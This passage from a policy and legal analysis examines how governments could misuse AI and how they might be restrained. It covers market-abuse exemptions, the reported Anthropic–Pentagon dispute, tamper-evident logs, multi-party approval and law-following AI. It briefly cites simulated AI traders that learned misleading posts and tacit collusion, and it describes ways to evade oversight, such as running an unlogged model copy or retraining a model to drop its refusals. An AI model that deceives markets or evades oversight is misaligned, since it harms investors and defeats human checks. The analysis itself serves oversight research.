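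Byrd's simulated trader discovered on its own that misleading posts were useful. If a real fund used such a program, a prosecutor under section 9(a)(2) would have to prove that someone meant to induce others to trade, and the engineers could truthfully say they wanted only profit. A cartel case over the colluding programs in Dou and colleagues' experiments would be even harder to bring, because the programs never exchanged a message.

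The fund's legal position would be much worse if it kept the program running after an employee noticed the pattern. A modern AI agent might also leave a written plan that mentions drawing in buyers. The plan would be useful evidence, but a court would still have to decide whose purpose it expressed.

European supervisors have an easier task because the ban on misleading trades in *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* depends on the trades' likely effect, and the regulation names algorithmic trading as one way to commit the offence. An annex lists warning signs for supervisors to consider, though none proves manipulation by itself. The ban on false statements covers anyone who "knew, or ought to have known" that they were false, so the owner of a program that posts unchecked claims could not rely on ignorance. However, the separate EU directive on criminal penalties requires member states to punish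 only intentional abuse.

Rules that depend on intent are especially easy for a government to evade. A minister could order an AI to raise the return on the national reserves, then deliberately avoid learning how it did so.

### The exemption for governments

A US official who manipulates a market might not need an excuse under the Exchange Act. Section 3(c), which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 3 definitions and application*, exempts US executive departments and independent agencies, and their staff and agents acting in the course of official duty, from any provision of the Act that does not name them.

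The exemption applies whatever the department's reason for trading. If an American intelligence agency drove up a share's price and then sold to the investors who had followed it in, neither section 9(a)(2) nor Rule 10b-5 would apply to the agency. A prosecutor could argue that fraud is never part of an official's duty, but that would be hard to maintain if the official's superiors had ordered the trades.

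The European exemption is narrower. Article 6 of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) covers a member state's trades "in pursuit of monetary, exchange rate or public debt management policy", with additions for climate, farming and fisheries policy. It would not protect a European spy agency that inflated a share's price, although the agency's own national supervisor might have to bring the case. The reference to exchange rates is the weakest point, since a government could describe an attack on a rival's currency as exchange-rate policy.

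Some foreign bodies enjoy the same exemption. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/461* (2019) lists central banks from 14 jurisdictions and, for most of them, a finance ministry or debt office. The list includes the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China, but not China's finance ministry or any body from Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commission can remove a country after a review, so a government that abused the exemption would risk losing it.

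Central banks can apparently work without an exemption this broad. The European Commission's *The International Treatment of Public Bodies* (2015) compared 13 jurisdictions and found that the central banks of Australia, Brazil, Japan and South Korea had no formal exemption from their own countries' market-abuse rules. Canada exempted its central bank from its manipulation rules but not its insider-dealing rules. None of the 13 exempted foreign central banks. Congress could therefore probably limit section 3(c) to trades made for monetary, currency or debt policy without hampering the Federal Reserve.

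### An official who trades on an AI's forecast

Suppose an official asks the ministry's AI how likely the government is to impose sanctions on a company. The AI has read the internal drafts and answers 90%. The official then bets against the company's shares using a private account.

The government's exemption does not protect this official, because Article 6 does not exempt employees who trade on their own account and section 3(c) exempts only official work. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that members of Congress and federal employees, including the president, have a duty not to trade on confidential information they get through their posts. Breaking that duty violates Rule 10b-5, so the SEC could sue and the Justice Department could prosecute. In Europe, the national supervisor could enforce the ban on insider dealing.

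The Dodd-Frank Act added a separate ban for futures and swaps in 2010. Federal employees and members of Congress who learn price-sensitive information through their position may not use it, in the words of the U.S. Code, "in [their] personal capacity and for personal gain", and a further paragraph restricts passing it to others. An official who traded for the government's account would fall outside this ban.

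A forecast is harder to classify as inside information than a leaked memo. European law requires inside information to be precise, but information about an event that "may reasonably be expected to occur" can meet that test. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a realistic prospect is enough, so a forecast that gives an event a 90% chance should qualify, while one that gives it 10% might not. Information about an intermediate step, such as a draft sanctions order, can also qualify.

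If the AI had used only newspapers and speeches, the official would have a better defence in Europe, because estimates from public data are not inside information in themselves, according to the regulation's preamble. The American rule for futures might still apply, because an official who gets a forecast from a restricted government system has obtained it through the job, even if all the AI's sources were public. A court might not accept that reading, and the same official could lawfully make a similar forecast at home with a commercial model.

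The rules also don't cover some ways to profit. An official who learned where the government would build a base could buy land nearby without trading any security. Proof may be the larger problem, but if the ministry logged every question its staff asked an AI, investigators could compare the times of the questions with the times of the trades.

An old farming rule in the U.S. Code, *Disclosure of crop information and speculation thereon*, covers American crop information that the government must withhold until a fixed time. It forbids federal officials to leak this information or use it to speculate. This approach is simpler because investigators do not have to decide whether the information was precise. Congress could write a similar rule for forecasts from government AI systems and bar everyone with access to them from trading in the assets concerned.

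### A finance ministry that supports its own bonds

A finance ministry might tell an AI to keep the interest rate on its ten-year bonds below 5%, and the AI might buy bonds whenever their price fell. Market-abuse law would hardly apply. In Europe, Article 6 of the Market Abuse Regulation exempts public debt management. In the United States, section 3(c) of the Securities Exchange Act exempts the Treasury, and the main bans in section 9 don't cover Treasury bonds, no matter who trades them.

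Using an AI to raise the price of a government's bonds is not necessarily misuse. Central banks have bought government bonds on a vast scale, usually after announcing their plans, so investors could take those plans into account. It would become deceptive if the AI placed fake orders, or spread a rumour about a large foreign buyer, because this cost less than real purchases. Article 6 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation exempts "transactions, orders or behaviour" in pursuit of public debt policy, which seems broad enough to include both tactics. If so, investors would have paid too much and the supervisor could do nothing under the regulation.

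A foreign supervisor might have a better legal case, because the European regulation also applies to conduct abroad that affects instruments traded in the EU. If China's finance ministry manipulated its bonds in a European market, it could not claim to be on the Commission's list. But a European supervisor could hardly make the ministry hand over the AI's records, and the ministry probably wouldn't pay a fine.

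The ministry's staff would still be covered as individuals. An employee who knew when the AI was going to buy and bought first through a private account would break the same rules as the official in the sanctions example.

### A foreign agency that attacks banks and bets on the fall

The Atlantic Council describes a scenario in which hackers lock a bank's computers while their partners bet against bank shares. The legal problem is harder if a foreign intelligence agency does both.

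European law covers the bet quite well. The agency has inside information because it knows the attack is coming and other investors do not. The European Union's ban on insider dealing expressly includes people who have such information through "being involved in criminal activities". American insider-dealing law usually requires the trader to have deceived someone or broken a duty of confidence, and a foreign spy owes no such duty to the bank's shareholders. Prosecutors could instead charge the hackers under computer-crime law. If the agency also spread false reports of bank failures while it traded, section 9's ban on misleading statements could apply.

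Bringing the state itself to court is harder. The Exchange Act counts a government as a "person", and its section 3(c) exempts only American agencies. But the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 prevents American courts from hearing a civil suit against a foreign state unless an exception applies.

The most useful exception concerns commercial activity. In 1992 the Supreme Court let bondholders sue Argentina because a state that issues bonds acts like any private player in the market, whatever its purpose. Selling borrowed shares through a New York broker would probably count as commercial too, so the SEC could have a case over the trades. Hacking, which would cause most of the bank's losses, would not count. Another exception covers injury and property damage, but courts have required the whole wrong to take place in the United States. In 2017 an appeals court relied on that requirement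 to dismiss a suit by an American who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware from abroad.

Criminal law offers a little more recourse. In a 2023 case against the Turkish bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court ruled that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 does not shield state-owned companies from prosecution. The ruling does not settle whether prosecutors could charge a ministry or a spy agency. They can charge the people involved, as they did in 2021 when they accused three North Korean programmers of trying to steal more than $1.3 billion. A trial is unlikely while North Korea protects them.

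Authorities can reach money more easily than they can reach the people involved. The SEC can ask a court to freeze a brokerage account, and the president can freeze a state's assets through sanctions. Both methods work best when the trades pass through the United States or an ally. If the agency traded through a third country friendly to it, investigators might never see the profits. If it only wanted to cause damage and made no trades, there would be no insider dealing to punish.

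### Remedies against firms and against states

Punishment requires a defendant who can be brought to court, so it is a poor remedy against states. Measures that make an attack less profitable or less damaging are effective no matter who carries it out.

Exchanges can halt trading without identifying a suspect or a motive. American exchanges normally pause share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, pause it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Section 9 also lets the SEC restrict trading practices when prices are extraordinarily volatile. A pause gives people time to check a report, but only after a very large fall. According to The Regulatory Review, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon caused $500 billion in losses within minutes. That was only about 1% of the value of American shares, too little to halt the whole market. A state that wanted to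 cause disruption might also consider a halt a success.

Position reporting, which tells supervisors who holds what, could help expose market manipulation by a country's own government. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure* section requires the CFTC to give congressional committees traders' names and the size of their trades on request. A committee could ask whether a federal agency had bet on futures before a sanctions announcement. But the CFTC may also share its data with federal departments acting within their jurisdiction. Although they must keep it confidential outside legal proceedings, a dishonest department could feed it to an AI and learn which funds would soon have to sell.

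Reporting rules also have gaps when states trade openly. Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation exempting certain third country central banks* (2017) lists 13 institutions, including the Federal Reserve, that the EU exempted from publishing trades made to carry out policy. According to Better Regulation, such an exemption can be broad enough to cover the management of foreign reserves. A hostile state without an exemption could still trade through a private company.

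Supervisors are also using AI to watch markets. OODA Loop reports that the SEC's 2024 inventory listed 30 uses of AI, including detecting manipulative trades. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communication. These tools should catch careless firms. But Lin warns that large firms have more money and better technology than their supervisors, and also hire away their experienced staff. A state with a frontier model could have an even larger advantage. Even if the SEC could detect every manipulative trade, it would have no case against an American agency that section 3(c) exempts.

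Lin's main proposal is that the SEC and the Justice Department seek higher penalties from brokers and asset managers for misconduct involving AI, and be lenient with those that tried to prevent it. They would use a score that rises with aggravating factors and falls with good compliance. Critics say that making policy case by case leaves firms uncertain and can lead to unequal punishment for the same violation, and Lin agrees that clear public guidance should come with it. The penalties would not deter a foreign spy agency directly, but the agency needs brokers, and brokers who risked heavy penalties would have more reason to find out whose money they were trading.

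*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* raises the idea of "market manipulation bounty hunters". Rewarding outsiders might produce evidence that a supervisor would rather not look for, especially evidence against its own government. That evidence still could not lead to enforcement if the trades were exempt.

Two of Lin's other suggestions would do more against states. He encourages small investors to hold a broad mix of assets for the long term, which would leave a manipulator, whether a state or a fund, with fewer followers to profit from. That approach would not protect the shareholders of a bank whose computers had actually stopped working. He also proposes stress tests that feed financial firms false data made by AI. A firm that learned to catch the false data would be safer from any attacker, and nobody would have to prove who had sent it.

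The Atlantic Council's proposed Financial AI Fusion Cell is the only remedy designed mainly to counter hostile states. It would bring together the Treasury's sanctions and intelligence offices, the Pentagon's AI office and the FBI, and would share intelligence with Britain, Australia and NATO. The cell would suit the attack on the banks, because the FBI might know about the hack while a market supervisor saw only the bets, and neither could easily connect the two alone.

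The cell would not restrain the American government, and could make its misuse of AI easier by putting financial intelligence, military AI and knowledge of coming sanctions in one place. To protect their independence, the SEC, the CFTC and the Federal Reserve would be observers without a vote, so they could not block an operation.

The proposal's "canary orders" are test trades meant to provoke a revealing response from an attacker's program. A private trader who placed orders to make others react might have to explain them to the SEC, but a federal agency could rely on section 3(c). If the cell recorded each order's purpose in advance and later gave the records to a congressional committee, outsiders would have some way to tell a test from manipulation.

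## Who can restrain a government at home?

Market law leaves American agencies largely free to trade as they like, so any limit on them has to come from another part of the state or from the company that supplies the AI. Anthropic, as a supplier, tried to hold the Pentagon to two limits, and two courts have reached different results in the dispute.

### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to use their AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes what happened to Anthropic's agreement, mostly from undisputed facts. The military was already using Claude Gov on terms that allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance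 of Americans. While those two bans were in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

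Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. He relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating with Anthropic and now called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued. It filed in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

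### Why the two courts disagreed

Lin, in California, blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

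Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Lin's case concerned section 3252 of the military procurement code, which Congress first passed in 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against hidden attacks, which does not cover a supplier that openly argues about its terms. She also noted that Congress requires the Pentagon to explain why milder measures would not work, and that the Pentagon's letters to the committees did not do so.

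The D.C. Circuit applied section 4713 of a different code, from a 2018 law on supply chains. It covers "any person", not just an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

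Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the ban. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news story reposted by Formosa Deportiva, quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words describe different threats. The objection seems fair because every developer trains its models to avoid some tasks, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon call almost any developer a risk.

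The courts also disagreed about free speech, so the statutes do not explain everything. Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety, but they differed on whether those arguments caused the punishment. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas' argument that they did not, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and in January Amodei published a long essay on the subject, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

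Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memo said that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government therefore had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, and she held that it had not proved this.

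Katsas' account explains quite well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains poorly why the housing finance agency had to stop too, or why a contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work. Lin reviewed those wider measures, and the government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion.

Both rulings can therefore stand for now. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the government may not enforce the wider measures that Lin struck down. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has urged the judges to refuse.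 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to grant the request because the circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a thin basis for a forecast.

### What a refusal achieved

Neither court questioned Anthropic's right to turn down a contract. Lin also said that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

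A developer's power to refuse the government mostly ends once it hands over the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on Pentagon systems. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two bans, or of noticing if an officer had used Claude Gov to track Americans in 2025.

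This finding also weakened one of the Pentagon's main arguments. Michael had told the court in March that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that the company might hide something in an update. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin saw no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had offered to help the military change suppliers. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model.

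After refusing, Anthropic expected the full set of measures against it to cost 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. A company with less money might have given in before a judge could help. Trade associations for other contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment.

Anthropic also had an advantage most suppliers lack, because the government still wanted its best model. In April, while the ban was in dispute, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. A developer with a clear technical lead may therefore keep some bargaining power after a ban, but only until a competitor catches up.

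Nobody tested whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a model without its safeguards. If a court held that it does, a developer could no longer withhold even its own product. Until then, a refusal delays the government somewhat and, perhaps more usefully, makes the disagreement public. Congress and the voters learned what the Pentagon wanted permission to do because a supplier refused to allow it.

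### The restraints inside the state

Other restraints do not depend on the supplier. The table lists the main American ones.

| Restraint | What it can stop | Who can waive or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Unlawful ways of fighting, such as attacks on civilians | Nobody can waive it, but the president can pardon offenders |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons that have not passed a review | The deputy defence secretary can waive the review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive |
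| Congress's power over war | A long campaign that Congress opposes | The president can veto a resolution to end it |
| Congress's power over money | Programmes that need new funds | Agencies can sometimes use money they already have |
| Inspectors general | Abuses that continue until someone finds them | The president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can block some inquiries |
| Courts | Acts that harm a person who can sue | Judges may defer to the executive on security |
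| Staff | Anything that needs their cooperation | Superiors can replace them with other people or with AI |

The law of armed conflict requires an army to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. American courts can punish serious violations as war crimes. The same rules apply when an AI proposes the target, but guilt becomes harder to prove because a prosecutor usually has to show that someone meant to hit civilians or knowingly took the risk. An officer who trusted the AI's list of targets may have done neither.

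Enforcement of the law of armed conflict depends on the state that did the fighting. In 1971 a military court sentenced Lieutenant William Calley to life imprisonment for murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest within days, and Calley was free by the end of 1974. The law also governs how a state fights, not whether it starts a war, so an AI could help plan a war of aggression without breaking any of these rules.

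The rule on human judgment that Michael relies on comes from Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use in the field, but it does not ban them. Some defensive systems are exempt from the reviews if a person supervises them, which would probably include a supervised version of Michael's drone-defence laser. The deputy secretary can waive a review when the military need is urgent.

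A larger gap is that the directive covers weapons, so software that ranks targets for a person to approve largely falls outside it. The directive would not have required a senior review of the thousand targets on the first day in Iran, as long as people ordered the strikes.

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive, and the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, extends this requirement to waivers. The act also sets up a steering committee to study more advanced AI. The previous year's act states a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These provisions give members of Congress information they could use to pass a ban, but do not let a congressional committee stop a weapon it opposes.

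Congress has stronger powers over war itself. Only Congress can declare war, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report new hostilities within 48 hours and end them after 60 days, or up to 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. But a president can veto a resolution that orders him to stop, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. Trump vetoed such resolutions over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

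AI could make the War Powers Resolution easier to avoid. In 2011 the Obama administration continued bombing Libya past the resolution's 60-day limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. A government that fought with drones and cyberattacks could make that argument more often, and would have fewer military deaths to justify to voters.

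Money is the firmer control, because a president cannot veto Congress's refusal to provide it. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for American combat in Indochina from 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia ended that day. But this works best on expensive wars. An agency needs a budget to buy a thousand drones, but it can turn a general model it already has to a new purpose for the price of the electricity. Congress could address this by attaching conditions to the whole AI budget, such as a ban on buying any model for a listed use, though it would first have to agree on the list.

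Inspectors general investigate their own departments. The Pentagon's could read records that no journalist or supplier will see. But the defence secretary may cite national security to stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

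Courts can issue binding orders, as Lin did, but only if someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue because it knew about the ban and could count the lost contracts. People on a secret surveillance list would find it much harder to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and others who feared that the government was intercepting their calls abroad, because they could not show that it had done so. Foreigners whose government the AI helps to coerce would usually find it harder still.

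The remaining people who can restrain a government are those who carry out its orders. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. At My Lai, a helicopter pilot named Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of villagers and helped get the villagers out. Refusal of this kind needs no institution and can happen in time to save lives, but a soldier who wrongly judges an order unlawful may go to prison.

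Amodei worries that an obedient drone army would free a government from needing soldiers' cooperation, removing a restraint on its power without anyone repealing a law. AI could remove the same restraint in an office. If a government needed ten analysts to plan how to ruin a neighbouring country's banks, one of them might tell an inspector. With an AI doing the analysts' work, fewer people would know about the plan and be able to report it.

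### Where AI laws stop

Laws written for AI do little to fill these gaps, because most of them leave out national security. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, partly because EU treaties leave national security to the member states. If such a system is also used for civilian work or ordinary policing, the act covers that use. A company that sells a general model to the public must still follow the act's rules for such models, but the act does not govern a defence ministry that adapts the model to plan a war.

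The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty on human rights and democracy, has a similar gap. It excludes national defence and does not oblige members to apply it to activities that protect their national security. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but its definition of such risks excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These laws rely on the state to protect people from dangerous AI and were never designed to restrain a state that misuses it.

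Measures from the White House have a different weakness. The president can amend or revoke Executive Order 14409, like any executive order, whenever he likes. The order can change how agencies under him buy or test AI, but it cannot bind Congress or stop him from ordering a different use. The voluntary review of new models happens before release, so it cannot show what an agency does with a model a year later.

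On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls at the companies, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. Its reported terms put the duties on the companies, not on the agencies that use their models. An auditor might discover that a company had ignored its own rules to please the Pentagon, but would have no right under those terms to inspect the Pentagon itself.

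A legislature could close much of the gap with an ordinary law that names the forbidden uses, applies to every agency and supplier, and gives someone outside the executive the right to check compliance. Governments would object that such a law reveals their methods to enemies. That concern justifies keeping operational details secret, but it hardly justifies hiding whether the law permits mass surveillance or an autonomous attack.

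### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

Some researchers want to build the restraint into the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a core set of laws, including criminal and constitutional law, and refuse orders that break them. The agent would stay loyal to its user within those limits, unlike what the paper calls an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever its user asked.

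Replacing analysts with an AI removes people who might have refused an illegal order. Under the proposal, the AI could refuse instead. If an official told a law-following agent to search the bank records of opposition politicians, it would check the official's authority and the law on searches, and decline if no warrant or exception covered the request. It could do this for thousands of requests a day, and it would have no job or pension to lose by refusing.

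An AI agent that refused illegal orders would need to know what the law means, and governments have lawyers who can supply convenient answers. In 2002 the US Justice Department gave the CIA legal opinions that approved brutal interrogation methods, and interrogators relied on them. An agent that accepted such opinions would let the government authorize its own conduct. But if the agent rejected them, a machine trained by a private company would be overruling the state's lawyers, which is the "veto" that Hegseth complained about. A reasonable compromise might be for the agent to refuse only in clear cases and send doubtful ones to a judge, but much political misuse would be doubtful.

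Like any model trained to refuse, the agent could also miss the purpose of a request, especially if an official split the request into harmless pieces for several agents. An agent that obeyed the law would still not prevent misuse that the law allows, such as trades by an American intelligence agency under the exemption in securities law.

The main objection is that the state can replace the supplier. If one company's model refuses, an agency can buy another, adapt a model whose weights are public, or train its own copy to stop refusing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this easier because the Pentagon may exclude a supplier that it fears will block functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized". A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders is encoding restrictions that could lead to exclusion, since the government would presumably deny that the order was unlawful.

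O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to require AI agents that refuse clearly illegal orders, so that developers do not have to offer them alone. If Congress forbade agencies to use any other kind, changing suppliers would no longer help an agency avoid the refusals. The government could still break that law in secret, but it would need engineers to remove the refusals, and some of those engineers might disclose it.

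### Several approvers, sealed records and cleared auditors

Another way to restrain a leader is to require several people to approve dangerous uses of the AI. Software could enforce this by splitting a digital key among them, so that the AI would run an offensive cyber operation, for example, only after enough of them had supplied their parts.

Requiring more approvers to agree stops more improper requests, but it also stops more proper ones. Suppose each of five approvers has an independent 30% chance of accepting an improper request. The request succeeds about 0.2% of the time if all five must agree, and about 16% of the time if any three are enough. But if each approver has a 95% chance of accepting a proper request in time, the unanimous rule lets through only 77% of proper requests, compared with 99.9% under the three-person rule. A military that expects sudden attacks will want the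 looser rule, or an emergency override that a dishonest leader could also use.

These calculations hold only if the approvers decide independently. If the same minister appointed all five and could dismiss them, they might all decide as the minister wished, and the chance would return to about 30% under either rule. Similarly, American crews need more than one officer to launch a nuclear missile, which guards against a rogue officer, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Approval restrains a government only if some approvers answer to a court, the legislature or another party.

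Tamper-evident logs would help investigators after the event. The system would record each request and add a short code calculated from that entry and the code before it. Anyone who later changed an old entry would change every code after it. If a court or a congressional committee received the latest code each day, it could detect the change without reading the secret requests.

Some of the tools needed to oversee a government's use of AI already exist. Lin's ruling describes a monitor in Claude Gov that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block it, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An independent inspector with access to the scores would at least know which prompts to examine.

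The main objection to a log is that it may be incomplete. It can prove that nobody altered its entries, but an agency could run a second copy of the model without a log. Investigators could look for this by comparing the log with the computing power the agency paid for, but they might miss a small operation. A log also doesn't stop misuse by itself, and although it deters officials who expect somebody to read it, it does little to deter those who expect a pardon.

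Outside auditors with security clearances could examine the differences between the public and government versions of a model, question the staff who run it and compare its use with the contract. Unlike Anthropic, they would see the prompts.

The executive decides who gets a security clearance and can take it away, and American judges rarely interfere. In 2025 Trump ordered the removal of clearances from several former officials and from lawyers at firms he disliked. An auditor who found something embarrassing might lose access the next day and commit a crime by telling the press. Auditing would be a much stronger check if the auditors worked for Congress, had fixed terms, and could report their findings to committee members from both parties even after losing their clearance. A committee whose majority supported the leader might still do nothing.

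These measures work better together than alone. Auditors can read the log and make it risky to run an unlogged copy, and independent approvers can stop a use before it happens. But all of these measures depend on a government that lets them be installed and then obeys them. They seem most useful against a dishonest minister or agency in an otherwise working state, and least useful against a leader who already controls the courts, the legislature and the army.

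### How anyone could tell whether the restraints hold

The rehearing in Washington could settle whether open restrictions count as "manipulation". If the full court held that they do not, developers could build refusals into their models with less fear of a ban. If it agreed with Katsas, Congress would have to pass a law to protect such refusals. Neither ruling would show whether any of the other companies on the Pentagon's classified networks now provides the government with what Anthropic refused.

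Congress could test the technical proposals by having inspectors plant improper requests in a classified system without warning its staff. The inspectors would measure how many requests the AI refused, how many the approvers stopped and how long the auditors took to find the rest. Some requests should come with a false legal opinion or an order from a senior official, because an AI that refuses a junior clerk may still comply when a request looks lawful or comes from someone powerful. The tests should use the government version of the model, and another team should try to evade the safeguards by changing suppliers or running an unlogged copy.

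Exercises cannot reproduce a leader's determination to win, so real disputes will be better evidence. The strongest evidence that a government can be restrained would be a case in which a president wanted to use AI in a particular way, a court or Congress forbade it, and records outside the executive's control showed a year later that the use had stopped. Repeated waivers, dismissed inspectors and replaced suppliers would suggest that the restraints were failing, even if the government had won every case in court.

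## Can states bind themselves and each other?

Even strong domestic restraints may not reassure foreigners, who can rarely sue over a secret programme and cannot vote out the officials who run it. A foreign government would want a credible commitment, a promise that others believe because the state making it would lose a lot by breaking it or could not break it at all.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

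Patell and Guest start from the hardest case, in which the United States has a decisive strategic advantage and promises not to use it to destroy its adversaries as independent states. They call this policy "restraint" and see two main obstacles to making it credible.

Such an advantage makes penalties for breaking agreements less effective. If an aggressive government would gain 50 from dominating its rivals and lose 10 in reputation by breaking its word, it would still come out 40 ahead. To deter it, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain, and a state with overwhelming power might hardly notice a loss that looks severe today. Other countries would also struggle to punish a state that no longer needed them.

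The other obstacle is that the government's aims may change. Voters may elect a more aggressive president, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination is within reach. Adversaries may therefore doubt that a promise will be kept, even if they think it is sincere.

Having private companies build American AI does little to reassure rival states. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military writers treating Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A rival would therefore want assurances about the companies as well as the army.

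### Four costly signals and a guarantee

A costly signal is an action that makes a state's promise more believable because the state accepts a loss by taking it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds, according to when the loss occurs and whether it depends on what the state does later. A foreclosure guarantee goes further by making the promise very hard or impossible to break.

| Commitment | When the state pays | Concrete measure |
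|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public vow, backed by a law that makes the president consult Congress before using force |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Starting a research programme to make AI models follow published rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | AI chips housed in a country that could seize them |
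| Foreclosure guarantee | It gives up the option itself | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks |

Sunk and instalment costs are weak signals of restraint. If the aggressive government in the example spends 10 on research, it ends up with −10 if it keeps its promise and 40 if it breaks it, so breaking the promise is still worth 50 more. An aggressive state also has more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early war, because it expects to dominate everyone later, so it would be willing to spend 10 to look harmless.

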